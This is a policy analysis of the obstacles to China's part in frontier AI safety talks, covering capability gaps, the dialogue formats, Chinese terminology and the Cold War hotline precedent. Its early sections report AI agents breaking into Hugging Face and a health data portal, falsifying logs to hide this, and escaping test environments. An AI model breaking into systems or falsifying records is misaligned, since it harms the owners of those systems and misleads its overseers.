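# What limits China's part in international talks on frontier AI safety

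## Who talks to whom about AI safety, and why China matters

Frontier AI safety talks cover the dangers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, and what governments and developers might do to limit those dangers. Governments have held such talks since 2023, and scientists, former officials and company staff hold their own. American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, and their governments are rivals that treat AI as a source of economic and military power. China has taken part since the first global summit on AI safety, but the talks have produced few substantive agreements, and analysts disagree about why.

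### What the talks are about

Four dangers come up most often: AI-enabled hacking, help with biological weapons, loss of control, and military use.

Researchers have measured the first two in some detail. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, models could do only apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023, but in 2025 they began to complete tasks that usually require ten or more years of experience. In biology and chemistry, models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and at troubleshooting. The fear is that models will help people build weapons they could not build on their own.

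Loss of control means an AI system acting outside human direction in a way people cannot readily stop. Real cases occurred in 2026. VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

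On military use, the worry is speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions stay with people. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

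Rivals have a reason to discuss AI safety risks because neither can deal with them alone. Suppose an American company's agent escapes a test and gets into a Chinese hospital network. Officials in Beijing see an intrusion from the United States and cannot tell whether it is an accident or an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would convince the other in such a case that no deliberate attack was under way (quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). A quick, credible message could prevent retaliation without giving away any technology.

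The two governments also share an interest in keeping AI models away from criminals and terrorists. In May 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Their interests align less on military use, because each government sees the other as the danger, and Liao noted that China's army wants AI to act faster than its adversaries.

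### How close China's models are to America's

Chinese models are months behind American ones, though the size of the gap depends on what one measures. If they were years behind, the United States and its allies could settle most safety questions among themselves.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, combines scores from many tests into a single figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The comparison includes models up to December 2025.

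For 2026, Epoch AI instead compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. This is only indirectly a comparison between countries, but Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models. Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days later and scored 159.4.

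Those 7.8 points amount to a lag of roughly five to seven months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already passed Kimi's score in November 2025, five months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the top of the index has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace Moonshot would need between six and seven months to reach the level of GPT-5.5 Pro. The two estimates differ because the top score rises in jumps, and neither is exact because the uncertainty ranges around Kimi's and GPT-5.5 Pro's scores overlap.

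AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in the summer of 2026, measures something narrower, the ability to hack. Testers gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated company networks. One of these networks requires a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in most of 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because they rest on fewer tests, and it warns against drawing conclusions about anything other than hacking.

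More recently, however, the American lead in the hardest kinds of hacking may have grown again. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models. Anthropic and OpenAI had made unusually large advances in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI had said it could not predict from its own figures whether open models would repeat them.

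Caixin Global (2026) reported near parity, citing Stanford University's AI Index, which puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. A percentage difference in scores can't be converted into months, and a small one can hide a real difference on the most difficult tasks.

Four to seven months is a reasonable working figure for the lag in 2026. The lag matters for safety because Chinese companies often publish their models' weights. A developer that does so permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Anthropic, by contrast, kept Mythos from the public so that hackers could not exploit it. AISI's testers found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after a few repeated requests. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing at all. So if a restriction binds only American companies,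 the same ability may be available to anyone after a delay, often more cheaply. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

It is less clear how the gap affects the politics. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks it makes talks harder, since China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the American lead could help, because Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more room to approve discussions. Both can be right, since the lead can reassure Washington even as Beijing wants to close it.

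### Official, unofficial and multilateral talks

In official talks, which diplomats call track 1, government representatives speak for their states. The main example is the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to in September 2026, which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Only these talks can commit a government, but they are also the easiest for a government to cancel when relations worsen.

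Unofficial talks, or track 2, bring together researchers, former officials and company staff who speak for themselves. When serving officials attend in a private capacity, diplomats call the format track 1.5. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have gathered senior Chinese and Western scientists since 2023, are a well-known example. Participants can discuss technical detail and propose ideas that no official could, but their conclusions matter only if a government acts on them.

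Multilateral talks are also official and involve many governments. They include the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 and the work of the United Nations. Beijing prefers the UN. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that China wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A large forum gives China allies among developing countries, but texts that dozens of states must accept tend to be general.

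### Three levels of ambition

The least demanding aim for talks is an exchange of views, in which each side explains what it considers dangerous and what it is doing about those dangers at home. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that this was the most realistic goal for the US–China dialogue, calling the conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit".

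Sharing test methods or warnings requires more from both governments. On 10 November 2026, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that a warning system would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Sharing test methods is also sensitive because a good test of hacking ability shows the other side what its author knows about hacking.

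The most ambitious aim is binding limits, meaning written commitments not to build or do certain things, with some way to verify compliance. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Statements by leaders can look more ambitious than they are. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported Bessent's claim that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the meeting, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Until they do, the understanding is only an exchange of views, though an important one.

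### One Chinese word for safety and security

English separates safety, which usually means protection from accidents and unintended harm, from security, which means protection from hostile acts. Chinese uses *anquan* for both. The word appears in the Chinese terms for "product safety" and "national security", and Beijing applies the second term to political and social stability as well as to defence.

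In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the English version from Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The usual Chinese for "security risks" is *anquan fengxian*, which could just as well be translated as "safety risks".

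Suppose both governments signed a promise to prevent *anquan* risks from AI. If the word meant safety, they would have promised each other serious efforts to test models before release and stop ones that misbehave. If it meant security, China could keep its promise by guarding its laboratories against spies, censoring what chatbots write about politics and replacing American chips with its own. None of those measures would make an AI agent less likely to escape, and some would make contact between researchers harder. Xi's second phrase, about human control, does point towards safety. But *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on the meeting from Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese account mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

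The English terms have shifted as well. Britain founded its institute as the AI Safety Institute and changed "Safety" to "Security" in 2025.

### Who acts for China

- The Foreign Ministry speaks for China on AI abroad and issues the official Chinese accounts of summits.
- The Commerce Ministry handles trade disputes and export controls; in November 2026 it threatened countermeasures against new American chip restrictions, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.
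- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content and the AI services that companies offer to the Chinese public.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology steers and funds research, and sent a vice-minister to the first AI summit.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself abroad as the counterpart to bodies such as AISI.
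- The leading laboratories include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2. They hold the technical knowledge that any exchange on testing would need.

### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- November 2023: China signs the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first government talks on AI, in Geneva.
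- November 2024: Joe Biden and Xi agree that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- February 2025: CnAISDA makes its debut around the Paris AI summit; China signs the summit's statement, while the United States and Britain decline.
- July 2025: China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI.
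- September 2026: The two sides discuss AI during their trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).
- Late September 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Washington on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.
- 16 November 2026: The US Commerce Department tightens limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad.
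- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agree to keep humans involved in major military decisions.
- December 2026: The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

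## Three views of what stands in the way

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Their governments now have an AI dialogue, an agreement to open a warning channel and an unwritten understanding about military decisions. Chinese officials say American policy keeps the talks from going further. American sceptics blame China's political system and its wish to catch up. Several analysts, most of them in Washington, argue that the rivalry will last but that narrow talks can work in spite of it.

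Few people hold any of these views without qualification. The Chinese government complains about American restrictions and still attends the talks. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, doubts that the talks can go much further but sees some use in them. But the views lead to different advice. If American policy is the obstacle, Washington should ease its restrictions. If China is the obstacle, Washington should expect little and protect its lead. If narrow talks can work, both governments should choose a small task and start on it.

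### American policy as the obstacle

On 16 November 2026, two days before Asia-Pacific leaders gathered in Shenzhen, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning whether an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries would affect the coming meeting between Trump and Xi. Zeng (2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* that Mao called AI the common wealth of humanity and said nobody should draw ideological lines in the field or form closed, exclusive "small circles". About the Trump-Xi meeting, she said only that the two sides were in contact.

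Beijing usually calls American-led groups that leave China out "small circles". Mao's complaint is part of a longer argument that Chinese officials made piece by piece during 2026.

The argument starts from the nature of the risk. Guo Jiakun, another ministry spokesman, said in September that "no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To* (2026). Most Western safety researchers would agree with this premise.

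In China Media Group's Serbian-language report *Kina poziva više zemalja da istraže puteve saradnje u jačanju kapaciteta*, Guo also said every country is entitled to the basic capacity to develop AI independently and to choose a path that suits its own conditions. He was talking mainly about developing countries, but the principle covers China too, and it makes a chip embargo look like a denial of China's rights.

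Chinese officials argue that the United States is working to deny China this capacity. Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July that no single nation should dominate AI, and he objected to the "overstretching" of national security (Ng and Chan, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, Associated Press). He meant that Washington labels ordinary trade and research a security matter in order to restrict them. In April, after American officials accused China of taking intellectual property from AI laboratories, Guo called the claims "utterly groundless" and urged the United States to stop "technological coercion" (Xinhua, *China urges US to stop technological coercion*, 2026).

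On this view, Washington wants China's help with the dangers of AI while keeping China from sharing fully in the benefits, so any safety agreement on those terms would help protect an American lead. A Chinese official who accepted this reasoning would attend talks, since the risks are real, but would refuse to sign anything that locked in the two countries' current relative positions.

Much of the evidence for this view comes from American officials. On 15 September Bessent told a committee of the House of Representatives that it was important to restrict other countries' access to advanced chips. Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* (2026) reported that he also backed more open American models, arguing that they would make Chinese ones less attractive to users. Bessent also leads the American side in the trade consultations, where the two governments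 discussed AI that month. On 16 September China's defence minister, Dong Jun, told a security forum in Beijing that countries should oppose exclusive blocs and warned against a "zero-sum mindset".

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai make the case more analytically. They describe a "binary logic" in Washington, where the debate is about staying dominant and stopping China from catching up. They apply this logic even to Washington's conditional approval of some chip sales, which they see as a compromise by officials who want to keep the Chinese market but do not want China to have a steady supply of computing power. If the researchers are right, a looser chip rule would not show that American aims had changed, and Beijing would have little reason to offer anything on safety in return.

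That is a problem for the first view, under which Washington should ease restrictions to improve the talks. Easing them helps only if Beijing takes it as a sign of good faith.

Another difficulty is that Chinese officials still offer to talk while they complain. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. According to *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, the Chinese Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the charge had no basis in fact or law and that companies everywhere use the technique. The ministry said China would retaliate if Washington used the issue as a pretext for pressure. In the same reply, it recalled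 that Trump and Xi had agreed on a government dialogue about AI, and said China would take part constructively on the basis of equality and mutual benefit.

Guo took a similar position on 28 September, repeating that the UN should have the central role and saying China was ready to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue and other channels. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) quoted him as linking this to "constructive strategic stability" in the two countries' relationship. The official statements therefore support the limited claim that restrictions make Beijing unwilling to go beyond talking, but not the claim that restrictions make talks impossible.

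China would want American chips even if AI posed no danger, so its officials have a strong incentive to present the restrictions as a threat to safety. Their argument may still be right, but a ministry spokesman's statement is weak evidence of what China would concede if the restrictions were lifted.

### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 heads of American AI companies asked for something far more ambitious than a warning channel. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety research could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to follow part of the plan, and Elon Musk also backed it.

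Amodei warned in his essay that America and every other country would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. He wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but he also said that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". OhmyNews points out that Altman and Musk publicly endorsed the slower pace but did not say whether they supported the measures against China.

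Two days later a reporter asked Guo for China's response, in a question that named Amodei, Altman and Musk (Wu and Cao, 2026, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, Xinhua). Guo replied, "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance." He added that this served nobody's interests. Many headlines presented his reply as a Chinese refusal to slow down.

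The ministry's text is less definite. After the press conference of 15 September, Bloomberg asked the ministry to clarify the previous day's answer and to say how China assessed the risks of AI, including its possible use in making biological weapons. The reply appears in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026). Guo said that because AI was developing at "an incredible speed", it was even more important to adjust regulation and "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He said China puts equal weight on development and security. He noted that Chinese authorities had published version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework the day before, with a revised classification of risks and new recommendations on countermeasures. He answered the question about biological weapons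 with a general assurance that China works to prevent misuse.

Guo's "security" and the "Safety" in the framework's name are both *anquan* in Chinese, so his promise of equal weight could refer to either. His mention of AI "getting out of control" suggests he meant safety at least in part.

Guo rejected the language of threat and offered stronger safeguards and a UN-led process, but did not say whether China would slow down. The OhmyNews commentary concludes that Beijing would accept a speed limit on AI but objects to American companies setting it. That reading fits an editorial in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. But it is a generous reading. If Beijing objected only to who sets the limit, it could propose its own at the UN, and Guo proposed none. Xi has meanwhile been presenting China as a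 pioneer of open-source AI, which would spread advanced models more widely.

Any Chinese spokesman would also find it hard to welcome a proposal that came with an embargo. Amodei's supporters might answer that the slowdown is safe for the United States only with the embargo. Beijing's reply shows that it is unlikely to accept the two together.

Washington also rejected the idea. On 13 September Trump said that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, because whoever won AI would win everything, as Lianhe Zaobao's *中国外交部：散播AI威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* reported. He granted that the government could set up some guardrails, but thought "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. The next day he called efforts to slow development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Trump rejected the idea first, and in harsher language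 than Guo, which weakens the case for citing September 2026 as proof that China blocks restraint.

### China's system and aims as the obstacle

McGuire worked on arms control before he worked on chips. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* introduces him as the State Department's former lead expert on US–Russian nuclear weapons and arms control policy. He argues that if China believes it can catch up, it has little reason to accept limits that would leave it in second place. VOA reported that he said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the present relationship would allow.

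Amodei's essay contains a more exact version of this reasoning. He wrote that he did not want China to accelerate while America braked, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益* (2026). As OhmyNews explains his argument, the United States can safely slow down by no more than its lead, because any longer delay would let a project linked to the Chinese Communist Party move ahead.

Recent measurements suggest that American models are four to seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is six months, American developers could stop work for six months before Chinese developers, continuing at their old speed, caught up. Or they could work at half speed for a year, making six months of progress while Chinese developers made twelve. After that, the United States would have to choose between speeding up again and falling behind. This limit on how long it could slow down would disappear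 if China slowed down too, which is why Amodei says that a lasting slowdown needs China.

On this view, American developers could use every month of lead to work on safety, which is why Amodei wants both a slowdown and chip restrictions. He also wants Washington to act against chip smuggling, the remote use of data centres abroad and distillation. Amodei sees these measures as a way to gain time for safety research, while the Foreign Ministry sees them as containment. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the measures gain that time by holding China back.

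The calculation depends on Chinese developers keeping up their speed if American ones slowed. American agencies say that Chinese companies have extracted capabilities from American models through distillation. If that is true on the scale they allege, a slower American frontier would leave Chinese companies with less to copy, and they would slow down too. The American lead would then last longer than calculated. So the allegation that makes China look like an unreliable partner also weakens the fear that it would overtake a more cautious United States. Nobody has published a good estimate of how large the effect would be.

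Another kind of sceptic starts from what Beijing wants to do with the technology. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, calls China's intentions "revisionist", meaning that Beijing wants to change the international order, not just prosper within it. The institute complains that the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan mentions China only twice, and never in connection with the political goals Beijing pursues through advanced technology. It also dismisses a passage in the 2026 National Defense Strategy about a "decent peace" that both countries could live with, arguing that nothing in the document supports it.

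The institute criticizes American strategy as a whole, but its criticism also applies to safety talks. A negotiator who thinks China is mainly an economic competitor will look for a bargain that leaves both sides richer. If Beijing's aims are political, it may use the same talks to gain standing, delay American measures or learn what American officials fear. Xi's government would then have good reasons to keep the talks going but no reason to conclude them.

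Some statements by Chinese officials about AI risk support this suspicion. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, a senior Chinese security official published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. KPBS took this as a reference to the United States. A warning about AI that is aimed at foreign governments has little to do with whether a Chinese laboratory can control its own agents.

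Sceptics can also make an argument about institutions that would hold even if Beijing's intentions were good. American testers could agree with CnAISDA on a method for measuring loss-of-control risk, but the agreement would be useful only if Chinese developers had to use the method. CnAISDA is a network and can't oblige them to unless a ministry backs it. And if a Chinese company needed official permission to tell foreigners that its agent had broken out of a test, Washington could not tell whether silence from China meant that nothing had happened or that nobody was allowed to speak.

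These are empirical claims about power and secrecy, and they could turn out to be exaggerated. The argument from incentives is harder to refute, but it applies only to talks that would slow the leading country, because those are the talks a country that is behind gains from. No official talks so far have slowed anyone, and neither government would fall behind by telling the other that an AI agent had escaped. McGuire seems to accept this, since he told the same panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build some confidence between them.

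The leading country also has an incentive to refuse limits, because it expects to win, and Trump gives that reason. If rivalry keeps both governments from restraint, it is misleading to call the obstacle Chinese. The only part of the second view that remains specific to China is its claim about institutions and information.

### Narrow talks between rivals

People who favour narrow talks accept most of what the sceptics say about rivalry, but answer that two governments can compete to build the most powerful AI and still want to avoid a crisis neither planned. Such talks need very little trust, because each government takes part for its own protection.

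Bessent made the official American case to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times and other papers. He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries, whose interests "will not always coincide". He did not propose a broad deal or ask for concessions on chips.

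Analysts have tried to work out which events such talks could usefully cover. Triolo, the consultant, thinks a likely case for a warning is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects the two governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Under Triolo's test, the governments might often exchange warnings about events that had hurt nobody. Under Chan's, they would not use the channel until serious harm had occurred, and by then the injured side might already be preparing a response.

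Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings who works on security and technology, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Narrow talks seem to have the best chance of working for accidents and for attacks by criminals. The government of the country where an accident began usually has reason to explain it, so that the other government doesn't mistake it for an attack and retaliate. Both governments may also want to cooperate against a criminal gang. But a government that ordered an attack is unlikely to admit it through an official channel, and may use the channel to mislead the other. Sisson adds that the two leaders should hear quickly about any incident involving nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

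LaRoche's 15 November article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists relies on the first of these cases. He described an AI hotline as "a step in the right direction" for incidents like the OpenAI break-ins, where the danger is that one government mistakes an accident for an attack. He did not claim that a hotline would make AI systems safer. Guidance on building safer models would require a much fuller exchange.

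None of these analysts expects much soon. Sisson expected no major breakthrough at the November meeting, but thought even a modest agreement could be something to build on. Triolo believes a channel could stay useful when relations are tense if both sides can protect sensitive information. A report of an AI break-in may reveal which model was involved, what it could do and which weakness it exploited. If the other side could learn from each warning how to carry out an attack, the security services would soon stop sending them.

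Supporters of the third view expect so little from the talks that the view is hard to prove wrong. If two delegations meet and exchange assessments, supporters can call that a success, and if the delegations return a year later with the same assessments, supporters can say the process needs patience. A fair test would be whether the talks led either government to do something it would not otherwise have done, such as passing on a warning.

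### How well the nuclear comparison holds

Supporters of narrow talks often cite a Cold War precedent. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices for exchanging messages about their weapons. The American and Russian centres still keep a line open 24 hours a day. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, a piece for the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes that people often propose the centres as a model for an AI channel. She thinks the model could help Trump and Xi address AI risks if they avoid the original's limitations.

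The precedent is appealing because the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies with thousands of nuclear warheads when they agreed to set up the centres in 1987, and they did not have to settle their political differences first. The arrangement also survived the collapse of the Soviet Union. The argument is that the United States and China, which trade with each other on an enormous scale, should therefore be able to warn each other about a runaway AI agent.

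AI executives also like nuclear comparisons, though usually for more ambitious ends. Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman often brings up the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, when asked how the world might regulate AI. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian version of an article in the American journal of that name, cites these examples and argues that the comparison is misleading.

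The main objection is that the ingredients of an AI system are much harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can weigh and keep in a sealed store. Private companies also build most AI, under commercial pressure and faster than governments can write rules, whereas states built nuclear weapons and keep them under tight control. And AI is spreading into almost every industry and every branch of security, while nuclear technology has relatively few uses. A system of control that worked for nuclear technology might therefore fail for AI.

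The article adds that people who make the comparison overrate the nuclear record, since scholars still dispute how much arms control achieved and how long its successes will last. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, was also modest about that record, joking to McGuire on ChinaTalk, "We utterly failed in our previous jobs."

Another objection, a political one, is that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, which showed everyone what a nuclear weapon does. Fear of another nuclear attack helped governments justify agreements that required sacrifices. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that models got out of test environments and reached the internet without permission, but these incidents did no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives. According to the article, they probably can't create lasting pressure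 for oversight, but the world shouldn't wait for a catastrophe.

The reply is that the strength of the main objection depends on which part of the nuclear system one wants to copy. It is a serious objection to Altman's example, an inspectorate, because inspectors would need something to inspect and count. A warning channel only requires someone in one government to know that an incident has occurred, and someone in the other to receive the message and take it seriously. They can do this without counting every chip or model. Chan can therefore consistently think a treaty very unlikely and still see a place for incident warnings.

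The objection still has some force, and the first reason is private ownership. A government knows when its own army launches a test missile, but it may not know when a company's AI agent has broken into a foreign network, and the company itself may not notice at once. Triolo therefore says each country would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, officials could contact each other but would have no reliable information to share.

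The second reason is that the receiving government can't easily check what it hears. During the Cold War each superpower watched for the other's missiles with satellites and radar, so it could check a message about a test launch against its own data. Beijing has no comparable way to confirm that an intrusion from an American data centre was an accident. LaRoche asked how either government would reassure the other. A hotline would deliver the reassurance quickly, but the other side would still have to decide whether to believe it.

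Officials could earn some trust over time. If American warnings about small incidents repeatedly matched what Chinese network operators later found in their own records, Beijing would have reason to believe a warning about a large one. This supports Triolo's low threshold for reporting, because a channel used only for disasters gives neither side any practice. It also makes early, rather dull exchanges more valuable than they look.

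The precedent's timing is less encouraging, because Washington and Moscow set up the centres 42 years after Hiroshima, when they had a long history of crises and negotiations. Supporters of an AI channel want something similar before any disaster has occurred, between governments that held their first official talks on AI only in 2024. The nuclear comparison shows that enemies can keep a modest arrangement going for decades, but it is poor evidence that they will build one early.

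### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether American leadership in AI makes the world safer, which no record of meetings can settle. Much of the rest is about six questions of fact.

- *Do official talks yield anything?* People who favour narrow talks need at least one case in which a government changed its conduct as a result. If the record holds only statements, McGuire's estimate that the relationship has little more to give looks right.

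- *Do the talks survive new American restrictions?* Mao and Guo say that exclusion damages cooperation. If Beijing cancels meetings after each new chip rule or blacklisting, they are describing a real obstacle. If it protests and then attends, the restrictions may limit what the talks can achieve, but they do not stop them.

- *Can Chinese safety bodies commit the state?* It matters whether CnAISDA or anyone else who meets foreign testers can bind a ministry or a company. Narrow talks suffer as much as ambitious ones if nobody on the Chinese side can promise to report an incident.

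- *Can the necessary information leave China?* Chinese researchers and companies may publish a great deal about their models and still be unable to tell foreigners about a failure. The sceptics' case depends on how the rules treat the second kind of information.

- *Does the choice of forum matter?* Guo wants the UN at the centre, and American officials have put their effort into direct talks with Beijing. China might accept in a large forum what it refuses in a bilateral one, or it might prefer the large forum because texts there demand less.

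- *Do unofficial talks reach governments?* Scientists from both countries have agreed on more than their governments have. If officials take up their proposals, the slow pace of official talks is less of a worry, and if they don't, agreement among scientists says little about what either state will do.

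## What the official US–China talks have produced

The American and Chinese governments have announced two official meetings about AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Their leaders have also agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons and, according to the American government, other major military decisions. Almost all of this is still an exchange of views, the least ambitious of the three aims for talks. The September 2026 agreement to open a channel for warnings would go further, but only if officials settle how the channel works.

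### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The Geneva meeting grew out of a November 2023 summit at Filoli, an estate south of San Francisco, where Xi and Joe Biden pledged to start government talks on AI, as Xu (2023) reported in *Xi, Biden tackle pressing issues*. AI was one item on a list that also included military contacts, drugs and climate change. The following April, China's foreign minister Wang Yi and US Secretary of State Antony Blinken agreed in Beijing to carry out their leaders' decisions faster, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach five-point consensus at Beijing meeting* (2024). Officials met in Geneva a few weeks later.

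They did not meet again for more than two years. Shortly before talks resumed, Xiao Qian (2026), a deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, pointed out in her essay *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that the two leading AI powers had held no formal dialogue on the technology while accidents involving frontier systems were becoming more frequent. The change of president in Washington explains only part of the gap, since Biden's officials had eight months after Geneva to hold a second round.

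The Geneva meeting was a short exchange of views. A single meeting lets each side hear what the other fears, but it can't settle a test method or a reporting rule, because officials have to take a proposal home, consult other agencies and come back with an answer.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement rules something out, as the most ambitious agreements seem to, but a binding limit needs some way to verify compliance, and neither government lets the other inspect the software in its nuclear command system. Neither side gave up much, because few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine. The agreement is mainly useful as a precedent for later negotiators to cite. No working talks on AI were under way at the time, and the agreement led to none, so it is poor evidence that the two countries' officials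 are cooperating.

### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date or agenda. The South China Morning Post (2026) linked the decision to both countries' growing concern about misuse of more powerful systems.

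Fudan University researchers thought the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework and that the long-term prospects were good. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain. Both judgments were reasonable in May, when the governments had agreed only to talk.

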